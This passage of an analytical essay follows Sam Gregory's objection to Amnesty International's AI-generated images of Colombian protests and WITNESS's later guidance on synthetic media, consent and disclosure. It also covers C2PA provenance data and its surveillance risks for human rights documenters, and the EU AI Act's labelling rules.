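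Amnesty removed the pictures. Erika Guevara Rosas, its director for the Americas, said it took the criticism seriously but did not want the argument over AI to distract from the victims and their calls for justice. Pontone reported that the organisation had apologised, and quoted a tweet in which Amnesty repeated that it had meant to protect people, then conceded, "But we could choose drawings or other things."

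Gareth Sella, whom police had blinded in the left eye at a protest, supported Amnesty. He said that more than 100 protesters were in jail, many serving disproportionate sentences for crimes such as terrorism, and that two years later people still feared arrest or an attack in the street. "Hiding our identities seems sensible to me," he said. But his remarks defend the decision to hide protesters' faces, which Gregory did not dispute.

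### Gregory's objection

On 1 May 2023 Gregory replied to the pictures on Twitter with a long row of capitalised NOs. Human rights defenders already had their images and videos undermined, he wrote, and Amnesty should not contribute to it. He accepted that "there will be ways to use AI-generated imagery for advocacy" but told Amnesty that "this is not it". His comments to Gizmodo filled in the reasoning, which rests on four claims:

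1. Governments already dismiss real footage of abuses as fake.
2. What a large organisation does with AI sets a precedent for others.
3. Small local groups, which governments repeatedly try to discredit, suffer most when trust declines.
4. Amnesty had other ways to show the abuses and protect the protesters.

Gregory based his claim about governments on five years of conversations with hundreds of activists and journalists. He said that when officials call a genuine video fake, the people who filmed it have to prove that it is real. Some governments announce that fake footage is coming so that they can dismiss a damaging video as soon as it appears, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

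There is good evidence that people dismiss real footage as fake. In 2017, when Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, denied a chemical weapons attack, he said that nobody could believe videos because they were so easy to fake. Gregory later mentioned attempts to discredit footage of war crimes among the cases that WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force had handled. These examples don't show how often such denials happen, and people who come to WITNESS for help are more likely than most to have had their footage challenged. But they do show that the problem is real and recurring, which is all Gregory's claim requires.

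Powerful people could defeat genuine video evidence before deepfakes existed. Gregory points to the trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King. Their lawyers took the video apart shot by shot, and the jury acquitted three of the officers and failed to agree on one charge against the fourth. AI gives people an easier and more plausible excuse for dismissing real footage. Gregory has also noted that corrections may come too late if a video proves authentic weeks after people have dismissed it as fake.

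Gregory's point about precedent, that whatever rule Amnesty adopted might spread, is also plausible. Amnesty had no policy for or against AI images at the time, and told Gizmodo that it used them only to protect human rights defenders. Jumbert (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, cited other AI images of suffering, including pictures of refugees in Greece, but did not trace them to Amnesty's example. The criticism of Amnesty may even have discouraged other charities from using such pictures.

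The claim about small groups seems to me the most persuasive of the four. Amnesty has researchers, lawyers and decades of reports to support its claims. A neighbourhood group that films a police raid may have only the video. If Amnesty's pictures make the public slightly more suspicious of human rights imagery, Amnesty can withstand that much more easily than the neighbourhood group.

### Do labelled pictures make denial easier?

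That "if" is the weak point in Gregory's argument. Officials do dismiss real footage, but this does not show that a labelled illustration helps them do it. Gregory did not give Gizmodo an example of a government using an openly labelled picture from a human rights group to discredit a genuine one. Amnesty also withdrew its pictures within days, so the Colombian authorities had little time to use them this way.

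Amnesty's label was small and sat in a corner, where anyone reposting the picture could crop it out, as people later did with Sora's watermarks. An official could then produce the original and accuse Amnesty of inventing evidence. Viewers might also see so many artificial scenes of police violence, labelled or not, that they stopped trusting real photographs of it. Both are reasonable grounds for caution, but they remain predictions.

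For comparison, Jumbert describes probably AI-generated images of children sleeping in the mud in Gaza, which people shared without realising how they were made. Anyone who wants to dismiss genuine photographs of children in Gaza can point to such images. This shows the danger of realistic fakes with no label, but it does not show that the same danger would remain if they were clearly labelled. If anything, it strengthens the case for labels that survive reposting.

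Gregory's argument against the Colombian pictures doesn't depend on settling this. Amnesty had little to gain from them because safer methods would have done the same job, so even a small and unproven risk to other people's evidence was a good reason to avoid them. VICE noted that there were thousands of photographs of the protests and that Amnesty had worked with photographers there. Amnesty itself said many protesters had covered their faces, so it could have looked for photographs in which they were already hard to identify, then checked the clothing and surroundings for identifying details. It could also have commissioned drawings, as it later admitted. In the same series of posts, Amnesty published an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres, a political scientist who had lost an eye in the protests and found asylum in Norway, and who was willing to speak under her own name.

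The alternatives also explain why Gregory could defend deepfake satire and reject these pictures without contradicting himself. Sartori's orange is not presented as a record of anything, whereas Amnesty's pictures illustrated serious factual allegations and came from an organisation whose influence depends on people believing its evidence. Face replacement was valuable in "Welcome to Chechnya" because a real witness's expression remained visible behind the disguise, but the frightened woman in Amnesty's picture had never existed.

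### Where cameras could not go

Amnesty's point about darkness deserves more attention than its critics gave it. If police cut the power and then assaulted people, there may be no photograph to use, and a rape victim should not have to supply one. This defence fits the text about sexual violence, but it does little to justify the picture of police dragging a woman out of a protest, which Pontone described as a familiar scene from the strike.

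Jumbert also mentions AI images of Australia's offshore detention centres, where the case for AI is stronger. Those images illustrated testimony about places that cameras could not reach, so they did not replace the work of photographers who had been there. Someone who doubts such an image can go back to the testimony, provided the publisher makes the connection clear. The images can still mislead, because a generator has to fill the whole frame. If a detainee describes a room and a guard but not the walls, the lighting or the guard's expression, the software will invent them. Viewers expect an artist to have imagined such details in a drawing, but a realistic image encourages them to treat every detail as part of the testimony.

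Gregory's later remarks allow for this kind of work. *Fortify the Truth* (Gregory, 2023), a journal article published six months after the dispute, argued that video advocacy must adapt to software that turns text into images and video, which brought new ways to present a story as well as new disinformation. His 2024 thesis lists as a question for future research how human rights campaigners adopt synthetic media and deal with the risks to vulnerable groups. After Sora 2 appeared, he said his team was considering generative video for cases where nobody can reach the scene of a violation, and for telling personal stories. He added that many questions remained about how to do this, including its implications for human rights.

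## The conditions WITNESS set in 2023 and how they have fared since

On 28 June 2023, eight weeks after Gregory criticised Amnesty, WITNESS published its conditions for using AI images, video and audio in human rights work. Gregory was executive director when anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) wrote the guidance. They presented it as current thinking that other groups could draw on for their own policies, and asked for feedback. They did not mention Amnesty, though their conditions would have excluded at least some of its pictures.

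### Four general considerations

anlen and Vazquez Llorente began with other people's footage. An organisation that makes or edits media with AI should not undermine the credibility, safety or content of journalists, fact-checkers and other human rights groups. They gave two of the reasons Gregory had given Gizmodo that May, the precedent that global organisations set and the harm to small local groups. He and his colleagues were drawing on the same WITNESS consultations, so their agreement is not independent support for his view, but it does show that his objection to Amnesty had become his organisation's position.

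They also wanted organisations to disclose every use of AI, with labels and watermarks that the audience can see or hear and understand. A good label would explain why someone used AI as well as where. They suggested adding provenance data, but warned that doing this with open-source tools still took advanced technical knowledge.

On consent, WITNESS told organisations to consider who appears, which groups those people belong to, and what the piece is for. Satire may not need a politician's consent, but children, people with mental disabilities and people under coercion need particular care. The last consideration was genre, since viewers accept invention in a fiction film but assume that a report on abuses is accurate. People can also reuse a clip from one in the other.

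### Disguises, reconstructions and satire

For hiding identities, anlen and Vazquez Llorente accepted blurring, altered or cloned voices, avatars that copy a real person's movements, and face replacement as in "Welcome to Chechnya". Their conditions were that the person should give informed consent, the audience should know about any disguise that isn't obvious, and the result should preserve the person's dignity. A human should also check it for stereotypes and deformed bodies, and the group should ask whether anyone could reverse the disguise.

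WITNESS's 2023 conditions also allow AI to illustrate written or recorded testimony that has no pictures, as long as viewers learn the images are artistic and not literal. Groups may use verified information to reconstruct places that no longer exist or are too dangerous to enter. Recreating a dead person requires strict consent from relatives or the community.

Two prohibitions limit all this:

- Nobody should use AI to generate people and events where real footage exists and can be obtained.
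- AI should not autonomously edit the words or change the tone of testimony from survivors, victims or witnesses.

The first condition protects people who risk their safety to film, and audiences who expect real information about real events. It does not forbid altering a face or voice in genuine footage. The second condition was justified by anlen and Vazquez Llorente on the grounds that AI lacked the sensitivity and understanding to interpret testimony. That was a judgement about the software of 2023, and models have improved greatly since. A better reason is that a witness may have to answer for every word in court, or to her family, and should not have to defend a phrase that software chose.

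For satire, WITNESS called clear labelling, watermarking or some other disclosure essential as a safeguard against both the "just joking" excuse and context collapse. This went further than "Just Joking!", which had taken no position on labels. WITNESS also told satirists to consider how easily someone could remove the watermark and whether private people appear alongside the public figure.

### An invented example

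Suppose a cleaner at a police station saw officers beat a detainee. She is willing to describe it on camera, but she could lose her job or be jailed if the police recognised her. A human rights group could film her and replace her face with a volunteer's. It could also feed her account to a video generator and publish a realistic scene of the beating.

The interview does well on the guidance's questions. The cleaner and the volunteer both consent, viewers learn about the new face from a caption, and the group encrypts the original and tests whether anyone could recover her features. Someone who knows the community checks that the software has not lightened her skin or turned her into a caricature. Viewers still see her expressions. But the guidance has no question about whether her story identifies her. If only two cleaners worked that night, the story could expose her even if the mask hid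 her face perfectly.

With the generated scene, the group must first ask whether real material could explain the event. A corridor camera may have recorded the beating, and if the group can get the recording, the first prohibition applies. If the police have wiped it, the group must ask how accurate viewers would expect the scene to be. They would expect it to be very accurate because it looks like evidence, but the software has invented the officers' faces, the order of the blows and the detainee's reactions. A human can check the scene against the cleaner's account but has nothing to check the rest against. The detainee is also a real person whose consent matters.

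A realistic clip would probably not meet the conditions. Drawn images over the cleaner's disguised voice could meet them, with a notice that an artist or a program imagined the details. A group that cites anlen and Vazquez Llorente's guidance as a general ban on generated pictures of abuse is therefore misreading it.

### Where the guidance is vague

Suppose another detainee recorded the beating on a phone but is too frightened to hand over the footage. Whether it "can be obtained" depends on how much risk, time and money a group should accept, and anlen and Vazquez Llorente set no limit. The sensible reading is that footage counts only if a group can get and publish it without endangering anyone, after blurring or other disguise. Otherwise the rule would encourage groups to pressure frightened witnesses.

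"Autonomously" is also unclear. If an editor lets AI transcribe, translate and shorten an interview, then approves the result after a quick look, a human has technically made the decision, but the software has done most of the interpreting. The ban on changing a witness's tone also conflicts somewhat with the permission to clone voices, since a synthetic voice may flatten a sob or smooth over a hesitation.

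The conditions have a smaller inconsistency about disclosure. The general rule is to always disclose the use of AI, but the question about disguises covers disclosure only where that use isn't obvious. The stricter rule is right for face replacement, because few viewers noticed swapped faces in the 2024 experiment.

The most important condition, not undermining other people's documentation, is the hardest to apply because nobody knows how to measure whether one labelled picture has made another group's video less credible. This was already the weak point in Gregory's case against Amnesty. Nobody enforces the guidance. WITNESS can criticise an organisation in public, as Gregory did, but the organisation answers the questions for itself and can answer them in its own favour.

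### Consent and missing pictures in 2025

WITNESS returned to these rules on 1 May 2025 in *Submission to Call for Contributions* (2025), a joint paper with MIT's Co-Creation Studio and the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers. The three groups wrote it for a UN Human Rights Council advisory committee that was studying AI and creativity. They repeated that creators should avoid synthetic versions of things for which truthful material exists, and they now wanted consent to be revocable as well as informed. Revoking consent could affect a film that its distributor still controls, but it could do little about copies already on thousands of phones.

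WITNESS and its partners praised "Another Body", a documentary about deepfake sexual abuse that uses deepfake techniques to protect its protagonist. They also approved of "The Andy Warhol Diaries", which recreated Warhol's voice with his estate's permission and told viewers so. Documentary budgets are shrinking and synthetic images are cheap, so producers will be tempted to generate a scene instead of paying for archive footage. The groups' most practical proposal was to offer funding and market incentives for authentic material, which could influence producers who would ignore an ethical appeal.

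One passage in a later paper by WITNESS and its partners is looser than the 2023 guidance. Among good practices, they listed using AI "to reconstruct events and evidence" when the original images are missing, but elsewhere in the paper they warned about tools that fill gaps with whatever "the machine imagines might have happened". Generating images cannot reconstruct missing evidence, so the 2023 wording, which called such images artistic expression, was safer.

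That autumn, Gregory told Computer Says Maybe that OpenAI's Sora app treated taking anyone's likeness as "fine until you complain". The 2023 guidance instead puts permission first, with exceptions for uses such as political satire. Gregory said he worried less about people occasionally being fooled than about them becoming so tired of working out what is real that they give up, although he accepted that a single deepfake can do terrible harm.

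### Recording how, not who

Telling an audience that AI changed a witness's face does not endanger her, but a detailed record of how the video was made might. The C2PA standard attaches a manifest to a file, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Cryptography binds the manifest to the file, so people can detect tampering. For the cleaner's interview, an accurate manifest would record that a face was replaced. If it also included the camera's serial number, the place of filming or a preview of the original frame, it could lead the police to her.

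Gregory set out his answer before a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023. In his testimony, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that the public needs to know how people used AI to make something, and that this should not require revealing who made it. He wanted three safeguards:

1. Systems should protect privacy and let people redact sensitive details.
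2. Provenance tools for media made without AI should always be optional, though the law might require disclosure of AI content in certain cases.
3. Designers should plan for authoritarian governments that would turn the system against their critics.

He compared the danger with social networks' "real name" rules, which had exposed people such as survivors of domestic violence. He also warned against treating credentials as proof of truth. A state broadcaster can attach impeccable provenance data to propaganda, while a citizen journalist may leave it off for her own safety, so viewers might trust the broadcaster over the journalist.

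In written answers to the senators, Gregory noted that a clip cut from a longer video loses any disclaimer shown at the start. A clip from "Welcome to Chechnya" would lose the film's opening card but keep the blur around the faces.

Gregory thought people have a right to know about substantial AI use where they wouldn't reasonably expect it, but he advised against a legal duty to disclose all AI use in audiovisual media. His colleagues' guidance was stricter, which makes sense because they were advising organisations that depend on public trust, whereas a law also binds dissidents and people who use AI to tidy a photograph. He also told the senators that satire made with AI is protected speech, and that the vast majority of synthetic media is made without malice.

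Two months after the hearing, in "Fortify the Truth", Gregory placed provenance within a larger programme that runs from filming to preserving footage. He welcomed open-source investigators who verify videos together, but saw a risk of excessive scrutiny, and he wanted communities to have control over the new infrastructure. These concerns are related, because a system that helps a village prove its video is real can also lead the public to disbelieve videos from villages that don't use it.

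WITNESS had some success in getting these ideas into the standard. It joined C2PA and helped lead the group's work on threats and harms. C2PA says that since version 2.0 the specification has focused on the software that makes a claim and the party that signs it, and that people can add a named, pseudonymous or anonymous identity. In 2025 Gregory praised a new Google phone that let users prove a photo was authentic while protecting their privacy.

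Engineers are also working on the signature itself. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer of human rights abuses who wants to show an affiliation with a news agency but stay anonymous. The agency would also rather not be able to identify the photographer, so that no government could force it to reveal the name.

### WITNESS's 2026 warning

On 8 July 2026, while Gregory was still in charge, WITNESS launched a report in Geneva on how provenance data could be used for surveillance. Jacobo Castellanos was its lead author, and around thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). Castellanos and his colleagues described seven scenarios and three routes to harm, namely misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and careless implementation.

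Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of the scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name and email when she sets up her editing software. By default, the software attaches them to everything she exports, and she has never opened the settings panel where she could turn this off. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but her name is still attached to it, even though she has not used AI.

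Another scenario is more troubling for Gregory's principle, because the record of how footage was made reveals who made it. A human rights group leaves its name off footage from a war zone but signs its work openly in safer countries. Both sets of files carry the signature of the same editing tool. Few people in the war zone use that tool, so a government can compare the files and work out which group was there. Castellanos and his colleagues warn that times, places and device identifiers can also reveal a group's identity when someone collects them across months of work. Leaving out names is therefore necessary but not enough. Groups at risk also need to remove or generalise technical details, or use tools that many other people use.

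Checking a picture's credentials may also expose the viewer, because some software can send the viewer's IP address, approximate location and the time of the check to an outside server.

The scenarios are fictional, so they show how these harms could happen, not how often. The filmmaker's case is easy to believe because it needs only a bad default setting. A government could also require journalists to register their identities before their work can carry verified credentials, and WITNESS says this would require no changes to the C2PA specification. Castellanos did not want to abandon provenance. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, he said at the launch that the infrastructure should both authenticate content and protect the people who create it.

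### The EU's rules and satire

The warning came weeks before the European Union's transparency rules took effect at the beginning of August 2026. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must mark their output in a machine-readable way, and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must tell the audience. If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, its makers need only disclose that it contains deepfakes, and can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The duty to add machine-readable marks has no matching exception for satire.

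This is close to what Gregory wanted for satire. An artist such as Bill Posters, who thought an introductory text would weaken "Spectre", could probably put the notice somewhere less intrusive. But an unobtrusive notice is easily lost when a video is reposted, and the machine-readable mark may be lost too, since screenshots and most uploads strip C2PA data. The word "evidently" is also open to interpretation, because viewers in Brussels may miss a joke that is obvious in Brazil. A documentary with disguised witnesses might qualify as a creative work, but a human rights group presenting the same interview as evidence should assume it needs a plain label, which WITNESS would want anyway.

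Neither the EU's law nor a similar one in California requires C2PA by name, but AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* calls it the leading way to comply and reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated they will adopt it. As more software includes C2PA by default, more people will use it without having chosen to, like WITNESS's filmmaker. WITNESS has also lobbied in California and New York for provenance rules that protect personal data, according to its *Reality Check*.

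Techdirt has a different complaint, that a label saying only "AI was used" does not distinguish deception from help for disabled people and those writing in a second language. Gregory made much the same point to the senators in 2023, citing dyslexic people who use AI to clarify their writing. He proposed a label that explains what the AI did, which is more informative but harder to fit on a phone screen.

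### After Gregory's departure

WITNESS kept to his principle after he left. On 25 November 2026, Castellanos and Santos asked in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* whether human rights law needs a new right, or a new reading of old ones, to protect people's shared ability to establish what happened. They wrote that any such framework should protect information about how content was made without revealing who made it. They also opposed putting new burdens of proof on the people least able to bear them, and acknowledged that most content still carries no provenance data.

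Castellanos and Santos listed five things worth protecting, including the ability of authentic testimony to be believed and freedom from impersonation. They defined freedom from impersonation as protection from having one's face, voice or identity used in fabricated content, and made no exception for satire. Read literally, this definition would let Mark Zuckerberg object to "Spectre". They presumably don't intend this, since they also say the framework must strengthen freedom of expression and the right to challenge power. If the idea becomes law, its drafters will need to include the exception for political satire that anlen and Vazquez Llorente made in 2023.
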